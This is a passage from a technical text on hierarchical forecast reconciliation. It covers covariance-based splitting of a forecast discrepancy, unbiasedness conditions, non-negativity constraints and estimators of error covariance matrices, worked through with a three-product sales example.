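The following table compares four ways to divide the discrepancy of 15. The last column shows the sum of the three products' error variances after each split, assuming that W is correct, the aggregate forecast is exact and the forecaster uses the same shares every month. This sum is 44 for the starting forecasts.

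| Split of the discrepancy | Changes | x′W⁻¹x | Sum of error variances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariance shares | 6, 9, 0 | 4.5 | 18.0 |
| Variances only | 5.5, 8.5, 1.0 | 4.9 | 18.3 |
| Forecast shares | 7.5, 4.5, 3 | 9.3 | 25.0 |
| Equal | 5, 5, 5 | 13.7 | 27.3 |

Any of these splits is much better than ignoring an exact forecast of the total. The choice of shares matters less than using the total, but splitting equally still leaves about 50% more error than the covariance split. If the errors are normally distributed, the set of errors implied by the covariance split is nearly 100 times as likely as the set implied by the equal split.

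Splitting the discrepancy by W makes sense only if the aggregate forecast is evidence about what will happen. West contrasts this with imposed totals, such as a what-if figure. If 215 is a sales target, it may contain no information about demand, so the forecaster would have no reason to revise any beliefs about the products but would still have to provide numbers that add up to 215. West treats this as a decision and chooses the numbers with the lowest expected loss under the original forecasts. When the loss from an error is its square divided by a weight kᵢ, so that errors in series with large weights matter less, series i receives kᵢ/(k₁ + … + kₙ) of the discrepancy. This formula has the same form as the covariance split, but the shares depend on how much errors in each series matter to the company instead of on the covariances.

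In one of West's examples, two skewed series have medians of 7 and 14, and the imposed total is 14.7. If loss is proportional to the absolute error, the best pair of forecasts is the same whether the correlation between the logarithms of the two series is −0.7, 0 or 0.7. The covariance formula would instead give the first series shares of the discrepancy of about −0.16, 0.09 and 0.21 respectively. So before using the formula on a figure from head office, it is worth finding out whether the figure is a forecast or a target.

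### When simpler splits are right

The covariance split reduces to several of the simpler splits under different assumptions about the errors. An equal split is right if all the rows of W have the same sum. This happens when the errors have equal variances and are either uncorrelated or have the same covariance for every pair.

Forecast shares are right if the errors are uncorrelated and their variances are proportional to the starting forecasts. The row sums are then proportional to b̂, and

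b̃ = b̂ + b̂ × d/(1′b̂) = b̂ × â/(1′b̂).

Counts of independent events, such as purchases by many separate customers, often behave roughly like this, because their variance is close to their mean. Forecast shares are also right when all the forecasts are always wrong by the same percentage as each other. Each covariance is then proportional to the product of two starting forecasts, so the row sums are again proportional to b̂. A mixture of the two patterns gives the same result. Without using covariances, West shows that forecast shares also minimize the expected absolute error under an imposed total when each series follows an exponential distribution.

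However, forecast shares do not suit every group of series with similar percentage errors. If the percentage errors are equally large but independent, the standard deviations are proportional to the starting forecasts, and the variances are proportional to their squares. For starting forecasts of 100, 60 and 40, the covariance shares would then be about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, compared with forecast shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The biggest product should take about two thirds of the discrepancy because its error accounts for that share of the variance of the summed errors.

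Historical shares require two conditions, since they replace the starting forecasts as well as the split of the discrepancy. First, the starting forecasts must themselves follow the historical shares p, so that b̂ = pm, where m is the forecaster's provisional figure for the total. Second, the covariance shares must also equal p. Then

b̃ = pm + p(â − m) = pâ,

and the provisional figure drops out. Both conditions hold if each series is a fixed proportion of the total plus some noise that has nothing to do with the size of the total. The second condition fails for the monthly sales in the previous section, where an unexpectedly high total is a reason to lower product 1's share.

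### Several aggregates at once

Companies often have forecasts of several aggregates, for example one per region. Let C be the top part of the summing matrix S, with one row for each of these aggregates. If â is now the column of aggregate forecasts, there is one discrepancy per aggregate, and the split becomes

b̃ = b̂ + WC′(CWC′)⁻¹(â − Cb̂).

WC′ contains the covariance of each series' error with the summed error of each aggregate, and CWC′ contains the variances and covariances of the summed errors. Multiplying WC′ by the inverse of CWC′ gives a matrix of multiple-regression coefficients. With a single total, C is the row 1′, and the formula reduces to g.

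Suppose the company's products 2 and 3 come from the same factory, whose manager forecasts that it will sell 104 thousand units. The starting forecasts add up to 100, so there is a second discrepancy of 4 besides the 15 for the total. The matrices are

```
         [ 20   4 ]                              
WC'   =  [ 30  24 ]        CWC'  =  [ 50  30 ]
         [  0   2 ]                 [ 30  26 ]

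                    [  1.00  -1.00 ]
WC'(CWC')^-1   =    [  0.15   0.75 ]
                    [ -0.15   0.25 ]
```

The first row of the last matrix changes product 1 by 15 − 4 = 11, to 111, the only value consistent with both the total and the factory's forecast. Product 2 changes by 0.15 × 15 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.25, to 65.25, and product 3 by −1.25, to 38.75. Splitting the total alone had put the factory's two products at 69 + 40 = 109. The manager's forecast is 5 lower, which moves 5 thousand units to product 1 and lowers the forecast for product 3, whose errors tend to go in the opposite direction to product 1's.

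Di Fonzo and Girolimetto call this kind of adjustment level conditional reconciliation when the aggregates make up one level of a hierarchy, such as all the regions. The forecasts for that level stay fixed, and those below are adjusted to match them. The formula fails if some aggregates are sums of others, as when the list includes both the regions and the country, because CWC′ then has no inverse. If the regional and national forecasts disagree, no set of base forecasts can match them all, and if they agree, one of them is redundant. In 2021, Hollyman and colleagues suggested conditioning on each level in turn and averaging the resulting forecasts. This uses all the aggregates but gives up exact agreement with any particular one, so it is a form of full reconciliation.

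Forecasters can also apply the covariance split one level at a time. They divide the national total among the regions, using the covariances of the regions' summed errors, and then divide the regional figures among the base series with the formula above. If each region's starting forecast is the sum of its base forecasts, the result is the same as splitting the national total in one step. Forecast shares lack this property when the regions have their own forecasts, as the example with series A to E showed.

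If the errors in different regions are uncorrelated, the second step separates into one small split per region. Hollyman and colleagues (2024) make a weaker assumption, that the groups at the bottom of the hierarchy are independent once the level above is settled. A computer can then process all the groups in parallel, but a surprise in one region's product no longer affects the forecasts of the same product elsewhere.

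The forecaster also has to choose an order when the split covers several months. They can prepare starting forecasts for all the months and split each month's discrepancy separately, or adjust the first month before forecasting the second. In *Does It Add Up?*, Blagov and Krause (2026) work in quarters and prefer to adjust each one before forecasting the next, because an economy that reaches the adjusted figure will continue from there. If the split raises product 2's January forecast from 60 to 69, and its model carries half of any surprise into the next month, its starting forecast for February should rise by 4.5 before the forecaster compares February's forecasts with the total.

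### How uncertain the parts remain

Splitting a good forecast of the total should make the parts more certain, and W is enough to work out by how much. Let v be the variance that the forecaster attaches to the aggregate forecast, so that the total has an expected value of 215 and a standard deviation of √v. The parts are uncertain for two reasons. They would still be uncertain if the total were known, because many combinations of sales add up to the same figure. The error covariance matrix in that case is W − gg′s, where s = 1′W1 as before and gg′ is the table of products of pairs of shares. In addition, any error in the total passes down to the parts through their shares, and this adds gg′v. Together they give

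W − gg′(s − v).

The 2024 paper by Hollyman and colleagues applies this result to any weighted sum of base series in place of the total. (The preprint's general equation has the square of the new forecast's variance in the denominator. It should be the square of the old variance, as the paper's numerical example requires.) With v = 0, the result agrees with the formulas that West, and Corani and colleagues, give for a total known exactly. Blagov and Krause describe the same distinction in economists' terms for forecasts that depend on an assumed future path. A path that must hold exactly is a hard constraint, and one that allows some deviation is a soft constraint.

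For the three products, s is 50. These are the error covariance matrices after the split, with an exact total on the left and v = 20 on the right:

```
      v = 0                     v = 20

[  8   -6   -2 ]        [ 11.2   -1.2   -2.0 ]
[ -6    7   -1 ]        [ -1.2   14.2   -1.0 ]
[ -2   -1    3 ]        [ -2.0   -1.0    3.0 ]
```

With an exact total, the variance of product 1 falls from 16 to 8 and that of product 2 from 25 to 7. Product 2 had the least certain forecast and now has a slightly more certain one than product 1. The variance of product 3 does not change because its share is zero. Every row of the new covariance matrix adds up to zero because the sum of the three products can no longer vary. For the same reason, the covariance between products 1 and 2 changes from 6 to −6. Before the split, if the forecast for one was too low, the other was likely to be too low as well.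 Once the total is fixed, extra sales of one mostly mean fewer sales of the other. A planner who simulates sales of each product separately after the split would overstate the uncertainty of anything that depends on both, such as the load on a shared warehouse.

With v = 20, the entries of the matrix add up to 20, as they should. The standard deviation of product 1's forecast error is now about 3.3, compared with 4 before the split and 2.8 with an exact total. If the errors are normal, a 95% range for its sales is roughly 106 ± 6.6. As long as the forecaster adopts the aggregate forecast in full, v affects only the uncertainty, so the forecasts are still 106, 69 and 40. Corani and colleagues also add the variance of the aggregate forecast's error to the denominator of the shares, so in their version the total moves only part of the way to 215.

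If v equals s, the split changes the forecasts but not their uncertainty, and a larger v increases that uncertainty. With v = 80, the variance of product 1 would rise from 16 to 20.8. An increase like this means the forecaster has adopted an aggregate forecast that is less reliable than the sum of the starting forecasts.

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the discrepancy, so with normal errors a discrepancy of 15 leaves exactly as much uncertainty as a discrepancy of 1. This is hard to accept for very large discrepancies, which suggest that the starting forecasts are worse than W implies. West shows that a multivariate t distribution gives a more sensible result, in which the split stays the same but the uncertainty about the parts grows with the size of the discrepancy. The discrepancy in the running example is about twice its standard deviation, so the normal formula is probably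 adequate. If it were five times, it would be wiser to look for a mistake in one of the forecasts before splitting anything.

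## When a top-down split is unbiased

The error covariance matrix describes how widely the forecasts miss and whether they miss together. It does not show whether a forecast misses in the same direction month after month. That matters to anyone who holds stock, because random misses partly cancel over a year, while a forecast that runs 8 thousand units too high every month fills a warehouse. A forecast is *unbiased* if its error averages zero. Its *bias* is the average forecast minus the average actual value, so a positive bias means the forecast is too high on average. (The sign is the opposite of the forecast error's.)

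Many papers on hierarchical forecasting use "top-down" to mean splitting the total, and state that top-down forecasts can never be unbiased. Other papers present unbiased top-down forecasts, but they use the term to mean splitting the discrepancy.

### The condition GS = I

Let β be the column of expected values of the base series next month. If every input forecast is unbiased, the inputs ŷ average Sβ, and the adjusted forecasts b̃ = Gŷ average GSβ. They are unbiased if GSβ = β, and the way to make sure of that for every possible β is to require

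GS = I,

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Hyndman and colleagues write the condition as SPS = S, which is equivalent. In words, a method that satisfies it returns forecasts unchanged if they already add up.

Bottom-up forecasting passes this test. A split of the total by fixed shares p does not. Its G has p in the first column and zeros elsewhere, so with the pooled shares of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20,

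```
        [ 0.45  0.45  0.45 ]
GS  =   [ 0.35  0.35  0.35 ]
        [ 0.20  0.20  0.20 ]
```

All three columns are the same whatever the shares are, but the columns of the identity matrix are all different. Hyndman and colleagues conclude that no top-down split can be unbiased, even when all its inputs are. For example, expected sales of (105, 68, 42) and (42, 68, 105) both add up to 215. A method that uses only the total has to give the same three forecasts in both cases, so they can't be right on average in both.

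### Unbiased for one process

This argument rules out shares that are unbiased for all expected values, but not shares that are unbiased for the particular products a company sells. For fixed shares, GSβ is p times the expected total, so the forecasts are unbiased whenever the expected values are in the proportions p.

If the shares don't match the true expected proportions, the component forecasts are biased even when the forecast of the total is perfect. Suppose the true expected values are (105, 68, 42). Splitting 215 by the pooled shares gives 96.75, 75.25 and 43, so the biases are −8.25, +7.25 and +1. They add up to zero because the total is right, and they recur every month until someone changes the shares.

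Nguyen and colleagues give an example in which a fixed split is unbiased. In each period, a hidden factor, which could represent the state of the economy, equals 0.6 times its previous value plus a random shock. Each of two series equals 1 plus 0.8 times the factor, plus its own noise. The two series have the same expected value for any value of the factor, so giving each series half of an unbiased forecast of the total produces unbiased forecasts.

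Their appendix shows where the usual proof goes wrong. The proof correctly reaches GSβ = β, but the next step, to GS = I, is valid only if β could be any column of n numbers. If the expected values are always combinations of a few patterns, the columns of some matrix A, then G only has to satisfy GSA = A. (Nguyen and colleagues multiply both sides by S on the left, which gives an equivalent condition.) So GS = I is sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary. Wickramasuriya had described the condition as "if and only if" in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (2021), and she is one of the three people who corrected it in 2026.

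The correction is right, but it makes a split by historical shares unbiased only in a narrow case. With fixed shares, GSA = A requires every column of A to be proportional to p, so sharing a common factor isn't enough. If the first series were 1 + 0.8f and the second 2 + 0.4f, where f is the factor, the mix would shift towards the first series whenever f rose, and no fixed split would be unbiased at every value of f. The example works because the two series have the same constant and respond equally to the factor. This is again the assumption of a stable mix, which a forecaster can check by plotting past shares.

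### Splitting the discrepancy

Splitting the discrepancy needs no assumption about the mix. If the inputs are unbiased, the aggregate forecast averages 1′β, and so does the sum of the starting forecasts. The discrepancy d therefore averages zero. For any fixed shares g, the average of b̃ = b̂ + gd is

β + g × 0 = β.

The matrix condition gives the same answer. For the covariance shares of 0.4, 0.6 and 0,

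```
       [ 0.4    0.6  -0.4  -0.4 ]
G  =   [ 0.6   -0.6   0.4  -0.6 ]
       [ 0.0    0.0   0.0   1.0 ]
```

Multiplying G by S adds G's first column to each of its other three columns, and the result is the identity matrix. Hyndman and colleagues' proof covers only matrices with zeros in those three columns, so it doesn't apply to G.

The proof doesn't depend on W, so equal shares also give unbiased forecasts, as do shares of (1, 0, 0) or even (3, −1, −1). The shares don't even have to sum to one. If they summed to 0.5, the forecasts would still be unbiased, but they would add up to 207.5, halfway between 200 and 215. The shares need to sum to one for the component forecasts to add up to the aggregate forecast, and the covariances are used to choose shares that keep the errors small.

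The result also holds when a company fixes other forecasts as well as the total. In *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022) prove that GS = I when the company fixes any set of forecasts and adjusts the rest using the error covariances, as long as none of the fixed series can be calculated from the others. With three products, the company can fix the total and two products and get the third by subtraction. It can't fix all four forecasts unless they happen to add up.

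### Why forecast shares are biased

The proof applies only when g is fixed, so it does not cover a split by forecast shares. That split also has the form b̂ + gd, but both g = b̂/(1′b̂) and the discrepancy d change with the starting forecasts.

Suppose two series both have an expected value of 50, and the forecast of the total is always 100. The starting forecast is always 50 for the first series and either 30 or 70, with equal chance, for the second, so both are unbiased. When the second forecast is 30, the discrepancy is +20 and the first series has a forecast share of 50/80, so it receives 12.5 and ends at 62.5. When the second forecast is 70, the discrepancy is −20 and the first series has a share of only 50/120, so it loses about 8.3 and ends at 41.67. The first series therefore averages 52.08 instead of 50, and the second averages 47.92. The bias arises because the first series has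 a larger share when the discrepancy is positive than when it is negative.

For small errors, expanding the ratio to second order gives an approximate formula. Let m be the expected total, v the variance of the sum of the starting forecasts around m, and cⱼ the covariance of starting forecast j with that sum, divided by v. If the aggregate forecast doesn't vary with the starting forecasts, the bias of series j is roughly

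(v/m) × (βⱼ/m − cⱼ).

In the example, this is (400/100) × (0.5 − 0) = 2, close to the exact 2.08. To this order, the bias is zero when each series' expected share of the total equals its covariance share of the scatter in the starting forecasts.

The bias is also usually small. In the company with three products, suppose that the expected total is 200 thousand units and, as a worst case, that all the variance in W comes from noise in the starting forecasts and none from randomness in sales. Then v/m is 50/200 = 0.25, and the biases are about +25, −75 and +50 units a month. Outdated historical shares gave a bias of 8,250 units, so these biases are hardly a reason to avoid forecast shares. They become a reason when the starting forecasts are very noisy relative to their size, as they are for products that sell rarely.

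### What happens to biased inputs

Everything so far has assumed unbiased inputs, and real forecasts often aren't. Let δ be the column of biases in the starting forecasts and α the bias in the aggregate forecast. The discrepancy then averages α − 1′δ, so after a split with fixed shares g the biases are

δ + g(α − 1′δ).

The biases of the split forecasts always add up to α, because the forecasts themselves add up to the aggregate forecast. How much bias each product gets depends on which inputs were biased. Suppose that product 1's starting forecast is 10 thousand units too low on average and all the other inputs are unbiased. The discrepancy then averages +10, and the covariance split gives 4 of it to product 1 and 6 to product 2. Product 1's forecast is still 6 too low on average, so the split has removed less than half of its bias, and product 2's forecast, which was unbiased, is now 6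 too high.

If instead the aggregate forecast is 10 too high and the starting forecasts are unbiased, the biases become 4, 6 and 0. If the starting forecast for product 1 is 10 too high and the one for product 2 is 10 too low, the discrepancy averages zero, so the split corrects neither bias.

Forecast shares do better than covariance shares against a common kind of bias, in which every component forecast is off by the same percentage. Suppose the starting forecasts are always 100, 60 and 40, the true expected values are 7.5% higher, at 107.5, 64.5 and 43, and the aggregate forecast of 215 is right. Scaling the starting forecasts by 215/200 removes the bias completely. The covariance split gives 106, 69 and 40, leaving biases of −1.5, +4.5 and −3. Covariance shares depend on how the forecast errors vary around their averages, and there's no reason for a persistent bias to follow the same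 pattern.

It is safest to check for bias before splitting. If the aggregate forecasts are nearly exact and the errors are independent from month to month, the discrepancy in the running example has a standard deviation of about 7.1, and its average over 24 months has a standard deviation of about 7.1/√24 ≈ 1.4. Chance alone would rarely produce an average discrepancy of 5. Opposite biases can cancel in the discrepancy, so the forecaster should also check each product's average error. If product 1's forecasts have been 10 too low on average, adding 10 to its starting forecast before computing the discrepancy applies the correction to the product that needs it. Wickramasuriya reports that Panagiotelis and colleagues also favour correcting the inputs, and that in their data reconciliation reduced the harm when the correction took the wrong form.

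### Negative forecasts

Di Fonzo and Girolimetto doubt that a split of the discrepancy should be called "unbiased top-down" when the series can't be negative. The split can produce negative forecasts, and if a company sets these to zero, its forecasts are no longer unbiased.

The objection makes no practical difference for the three products as they stand, because the forecast for product 2 would become negative only if the discrepancy were below −100, about 14 times its standard deviation. But suppose that product 2 is a slow seller with an expected value of 5, that W is the same as before, and that the starting forecasts are always 100, 5 and 40, which are right on average. The aggregate forecast is 130 or 160 with equal chance, which averages to the correct total of 145, so the discrepancy is −15 or +15.

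| Aggregate forecast | Covariance split | With no negative forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 94, −4, 40 | 90.6, 0, 39.4 |
| 160 | 106, 14, 40 | 106, 14, 40 |
| Average | 100, 5, 40 | 98.3, 7, 39.7 |

The unconstrained forecasts average 100, 5 and 40, so they are unbiased, but half the time one of them is impossible. The constrained forecasts are always possible but have biases of about −1.7, +2 and −0.3.

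The figures in the right-hand column come from minimizing x′W⁻¹x, as in the covariance split, but with the condition that no adjusted forecast may be negative. The forecaster treats the zero for product 2 as a second known figure and uses the formula for several aggregates, because only replacing −4 by 0 would make the sum of the parts 4 too high. The total has to change by −15 and product 2 by −5, which leaves −10 for products 1 and 3. Given the covariances, about −9.4 of this goes to product 1 and −0.6 to product 3. If another forecast becomes negative, it has to be set to zero too. In large problems, a zero set early may turn out to be unnecessary once others are set, so it's better to use a quadratic programming solver, which checks for this.

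Zhang and colleagues add the same condition to their method and state that its solution is then no longer unbiased. They recommend the R package quadprog for small problems. They also warn that the condition can't correct a negative forecast that the user has chosen to hold fixed, so the user needs to check those forecasts first.

The objection is correct about the name, but losing unbiasedness does little harm here. Actual sales of product 2 can't be below zero, so raising a negative forecast such as −4 to 0 always brings it closer to them. If the aggregate forecast is exact, the actual sales satisfy both conditions, and the constrained forecasts, taken together, are closer to them than the unconstrained ones when x′W⁻¹x measures the distance. This is because moving a point from outside a convex region to the nearest point in it brings it closer to every point in the region. The forecasts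 for individual products can still get worse, since product 1 has to absorb most of what product 2 can't.

A company that wants to keep its forecasts unbiased can hold product 2 at its starting forecast of 5 every month. When the aggregate forecast is 130, the other two forecasts become 86.3 and 38.7, and when it is 160, they become 113.7 and 41.3. These average 100 and 40. Fixing a forecast in advance keeps the forecasts unbiased, whereas ruling out negative forecasts introduces bias because that condition takes effect only when the discrepancy is low. The drawback is that the company can no longer use the aggregate forecast to adjust its forecast for product 2. Zhang and colleagues fix the forecasts of rarely sold items this way for a Chinese online retailer, partly to shrink the problem from thousands of series to hundreds.

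Wang and colleagues adjust the total along with the parts, and weight each squared change by one over the forecast. They prove that this keeps positive forecasts positive if no series appears in more than one sum. That condition holds for one total and its parts, but not for a hierarchy with regions in between, because each region is both a sum and a part of the national total. The weights depend on the forecasts, so this method has the same slight bias as forecast shares.

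### Unbiased on average, or given what is known

A split can be unbiased on average over the year but biased in every month. In the sales table used for historical shares, product 1 had half of the sales in each of the three autumn months and 40% in December. Its pooled share is 45%. With perfect forecasts of the totals, this share gives 67.5 in each autumn month, when the expected value is 75, and 202.5 in December, when it is 180. The biases are −7.5 in each autumn month and +22.5 in December. They average zero because the pooled share is the ratio of average sales to the average total. The average of the monthly shares, 47.5%, gives forecasts that are about 5.6 too high on average over the four months.

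So pooled shares are unbiased on average if the past pattern repeats, but they are biased given the month, which the forecaster knows. A forecast is *conditionally* unbiased if its error averages zero given everything known when it is made. The theory usually assumes conditional unbiasedness given all of this information, including the past values of every series in the hierarchy.

Nguyen and colleagues call this assumption "a very strong requirement". The best forecasts from the same information would add up, so if forecasts computed from the same recorded history don't add up, at least one of them is conditionally biased. The assumption can hold despite a discrepancy only if the forecasts contain noise unrelated to the history.

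Nguyen and colleagues note that forecasts from models of single series can be conditionally unbiased only if no series helps to predict another, which is very unlikely in real data. Without conditional unbiasedness, the proof for the discrepancy split still holds, because it works equally well with long-run averages. If the starting forecasts and the aggregate forecast are right on average over the years, so are the adjusted forecasts. But the claim that the discrepancy contains all the useful information no longer holds.

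### Giving up unbiasedness for accuracy

An unbiased forecast isn't necessarily the most accurate one. Suppose that a product's expected sales vary around their normal level with a variance of 4, and that a forecaster estimates each month's deviation with an independent error of variance 1. The estimate is unbiased for every true deviation. Multiplying it by 0.8 makes it biased: when the true deviation is 5, the forecast averages 4. But the average squared error falls from 1 to

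0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8,

because the multiplication removes more noise than it adds bias. Over all months, the forecast is still right on average.

Wickramasuriya applies this idea to whole hierarchies. The minimum trace method chooses the G with the smallest total squared error among those that satisfy GS = I. Her version, MinT-U, drops this condition, so the best G comes from regressing the actual values of each base series on the forecasts of all the series. She proves that MinT-U's mean squared error is no higher than the minimum trace method's, both for each series and in total. The result for the total follows from dropping the condition, since removing a restriction can't increase the minimum.

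The gain from dropping the condition depends on the information used in the forecasts. Nguyen and colleagues simulated their example with two series and a hidden factor, using the ideal coefficients so that estimation played no part. When every forecast came from its own series' history, the summed squared error was 8.569 for the minimum trace method and 8.484 without the condition, a gain of 1%. When the forecast for one of the two parts used the factor itself, the errors fell to 4.343 and 3.952, a gain of 9%. The minimum trace method uses information about the factor only through the discrepancy, while the free regression can use the forecast based on the factor directly.

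These gains depend on knowing the right coefficients. Wickramasuriya tested estimated coefficients on simulated hierarchies of 43 series. With 100 past periods and positively correlated errors, the free regression cut the squared error by 87.5% on the data used to fit it but raised it by 9.2% on new data. A minimum trace method with a stabilized covariance matrix cut it by 17.3% on the same new data. With 500 periods, the free regression did better on new data, cutting the error by 31.0%, compared with 23.0% for the minimum trace method.

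The free regression is harder to estimate because it has more coefficients. For Australian tourism divided among seven states and territories, it has 56, while the minimum trace method has 7. Starting from 120 months of data, the free regression made the forecasts 5.9% worse than the unadjusted ones. When Nguyen and colleagues used 112 tourism series, with 112 coefficients in each regression and about as many months of data, the squared error rose by 341% with one type of input forecast and by 2,778% with another. With ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero, the error instead fell by about 10% and 7%. Dropping the condition can therefore improve forecasts even in large hierarchies, but only with another strong constraint on the coefficients.

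Wickramasuriya's method also requires series whose averages and variances stay steady over time, so she first had to remove seasonality and trends. Many researchers still prefer to keep the unbiasedness condition. *Robust optimal reconciliation for hierarchical time series forecasting with M-estimation* (2026), for example, assumes unbiased inputs and restricts G so that the reconciled forecasts are unbiased too. The free regressions also change every forecast, including the aggregate. A forecaster who has to keep the total at 215 can use them to improve the starting forecasts and then split the remaining discrepancy.

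## Estimating the error covariances

Covariance shares are only as good as the covariance estimates, which the forecaster has to make from past errors. The arithmetic is easy for a single total, but it is harder to find enough past errors that resemble those of next month's forecasts.

### Collecting the errors

The safest procedure is to calculate the errors the models would have made in the past. Suppose a company has five years of monthly sales and needs forecasts three months ahead. The forecaster fits each product's model to the first 36 months, forecasts month 39, and subtracts the forecast from actual sales. Then they add month 37 to the data, refit the models, forecast month 40, and repeat this until they have 22 errors per product. Adding up the products' errors in each month gives the summed errors u, and the estimated shares are the regression slopes described earlier. If the errors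 don't average zero, the forecaster subtracts the averages first. Archived forecasts that the company issued are better still, because they include any changes managers made by hand.

Many papers skip the replay and use in-sample errors, which are the errors a model makes on the data it was fitted to. The usual reason, given in *Coherent forecast combination for linearly constrained multiple time series* (2024), is that short series may not have enough data to set some aside for testing. Hollyman and colleagues object that in-sample errors understate the true errors of models with too many parameters. For example, if a model forecasts each month of the year by its average over the past three years, each average includes the value it is compared with, so the in-sample error variance is only two thirds of the noise variance. For a new month, the error variance is four thirds of the noise variance,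 or twice as much. If product 2 had such a model, its true error variance of 25 would be estimated as 12.5, and a split by variances alone would give it 40% of the discrepancy instead of 57%. The warning sign is that real forecasts have larger errors than the in-sample ones.

Using errors from one month ahead to split a total twelve months ahead can also give the wrong shares, because error variances can grow at different rates. The usual justification, which Wickramasuriya states as an assumption, is that the covariance matrix at a longer horizon is the one-step matrix times a constant. The constant cancels in the shares, so the forecaster doesn't need to know it. Suppose, however, that two series have uncorrelated errors, each with a variance of 1 at one month. One series follows a random walk, so its error variance grows by 1 every month, while the other fluctuates around a fixed level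 and its error variance stays at 1. The correct shares are equal at one month, but at twelve months they are 12/13 for the first series and 1/13 for the second.

Collecting errors at the right horizon fixes this but leaves fewer of them. Blagov and Krause, who reconcile 13 British series, need at least 13 past forecasts for one quarter ahead and 21 for eight quarters ahead, since the outcomes of the latest long-range forecasts aren't yet known. Long-range forecasts also cover overlapping periods, so consecutive errors share much of the same surprise. Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues (2025) write in *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* that there is no standard estimator beyond one step. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) reports that stabilized versions of the one-step matrix have typically worked best. A sensible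 compromise is to keep the one-step correlations, since correlations are hard to estimate, and combine them with variances measured at the horizon needed.

### Errors, not sales

The covariances should be computed from forecast errors rather than sales, because some changes in sales are expected. With the four months of sales used earlier for historical shares, regressing each product's sales on total sales gives slopes of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. These slopes mostly reflect December, when product 2 sells four times as much as in autumn. Everyone in the company expects that increase, so it doesn't help the forecaster work out which forecast is wrong. Using these slopes to split the discrepancy of 15 would add 3 thousand units to product 3, whose covariance share is zero.

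The covariance matrix of sales and that of forecast errors are the same if each item's starting forecast is a constant average, because the errors are then the sales minus a constant. Zambon and colleagues use the distribution of sales to divide a total randomly, which is reasonable because their method has no starting forecasts for the individual items. Hollyman and colleagues write of the covariance matrix of the data, but they calculate it around the predictions of a baseline model that includes levels and seasons, so it describes that model's errors. It suits a split of the discrepancy if the starting forecasts come from the same model.

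### How much history the shares need

With three products, two years of errors go a long way. If the errors are normal and independent from month to month, the standard error of an estimated share is about

√((Wᵢᵢ − gᵢ²s)/(Ts)),

where T is the number of months and s is the variance of the summed error. For T = 24, this is about 0.08 for products 1 and 2 and 0.05 for product 3. An exact total would reduce the error variance of product 1 from 16 to 8 with the true share. Using an estimated share adds back about 8/24, or 0.3.

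For the 1,000 products whose errors each have a variance of 100 and a covariance of 1 with one another, the true share of each product is 0.001, and the standard error of its estimate after 24 months is 0.0019. About three in ten products would get a negative share by chance. Knowing the total exactly could reduce each product's error variance by only 1.1, while the noise in the estimated shares adds about 4.1. The split would make the typical product's forecast worse, and the forecaster would need about 90 months of errors to break even. Giving every product the same share avoids this noise, but it relies on knowing that the products are alike. The estimators below bring in assumptions of this kind in different ways.

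### Choosing an estimator

The simplest choice is to estimate only the variances and set the covariances to zero. With 24 months of normal errors, an estimated variance is typically off by about 29%, so each of the 1,000 products would get a share of 0.001, give or take 0.0003, which is a great improvement. Girolimetto and colleagues describe this kind of method as fast and stable. It also works with series of different lengths, which is why Zhang and colleagues used it in one of their applications. The drawback, as already seen, is that an exceptionally erratic product gets 9.0% of the discrepancy when it should get 1.0%.

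The sample covariance matrix, at the opposite extreme, makes no assumption about which errors are related. Each entry is the average of eᵢeⱼ over the past months, and the matrix gives exactly the regression slopes above. It is hard to improve on for a handful of series with several years of errors. But for 1,000 series, it has 500,500 distinct entries to estimate.

Most of the literature compromises by *shrinkage*, which pulls the sample matrix part of the way towards a simpler one. In the usual version, which Carrara and colleagues attribute to Schäfer and Strimmer (2005), the simpler matrix D contains only the sample variances:

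Ŵ(λ) = λD + (1 − λ)Ŵ, with λ between 0 and 1.

The variances stay the same and every covariance is multiplied by 1 − λ. For the three products, λ = 0.5 turns the covariances of 6, −2 and −1 into 3, −1 and −0.5, so the row sums become 18, 27.5 and 1.5.

| λ | Shares | Changes to the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (sample matrix) | 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 6.0, 9.0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38, 0.59, 0.03 | 5.7, 8.8, 0.5 |
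| 1 (variances only) | 0.36, 0.57, 0.07 | 5.5, 8.5, 1.0 |

Shrinking the matrix always gives shares that are a weighted average of the covariance shares and the variance shares, so it amounts to stating a prior belief about the weights. *Online forecast reconciliation using linear models* (2026) describes a similar equivalence for full reconciliation.

Schäfer and Strimmer's rule for λ uses the sample correlations r:

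λ = (sum of the estimated sampling variances of the rᵢⱼ) / (sum of the rᵢⱼ²),

taken over all pairs of different series, with λ capped at 1. If the correlations are large compared with their sampling noise, λ is small and the matrix keeps most of them.

This rule can fail badly in large hierarchies because it is designed to make the individual entries of the matrix accurate, whereas the split depends on their sums. In the example with 1,000 products, the true correlations are 0.01 or less, while the sampling variance of a correlation estimated from 24 months of data is about 0.04. The rule therefore gives a λ of about 0.998, which returns the erratic product's share to nearly 9%.

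The entries of the estimated matrix should add up to roughly the observed variance of the summed errors, which is easy to check. Here they would add up to about 112,000, while the observed variance is about 1.1 million. A forecaster who sees a gap like that should reduce λ or use a different target.

One alternative target assumes that every pair of products has the same covariance. The forecaster subtracts the sum of the products' variances from the variance of the summed error and divides the remainder equally among the pairs. This needs only one more number than the variances-only method, and with the true variances it gives the erratic product its correct 1.0%. It would suit similar products much better than a mix of umbrellas and sunscreen.

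A *factor model* allows more variety. It assumes that a few common influences, the factors, explain why series move together. Hollyman and colleagues write the matrix as

W = ΔΣΔ′ + D,

where Σ holds the variances and covariances of the factors, Δ holds the *loadings*, which measure how strongly each series responds to each factor, and D is now a diagonal matrix of the variances specific to each series. With k factors and n base series, the model needs kn + k² + n numbers instead of n². For 100,000 series and ten factors, that is about 1.1 million instead of 10 billion, and each additional product adds only eleven.

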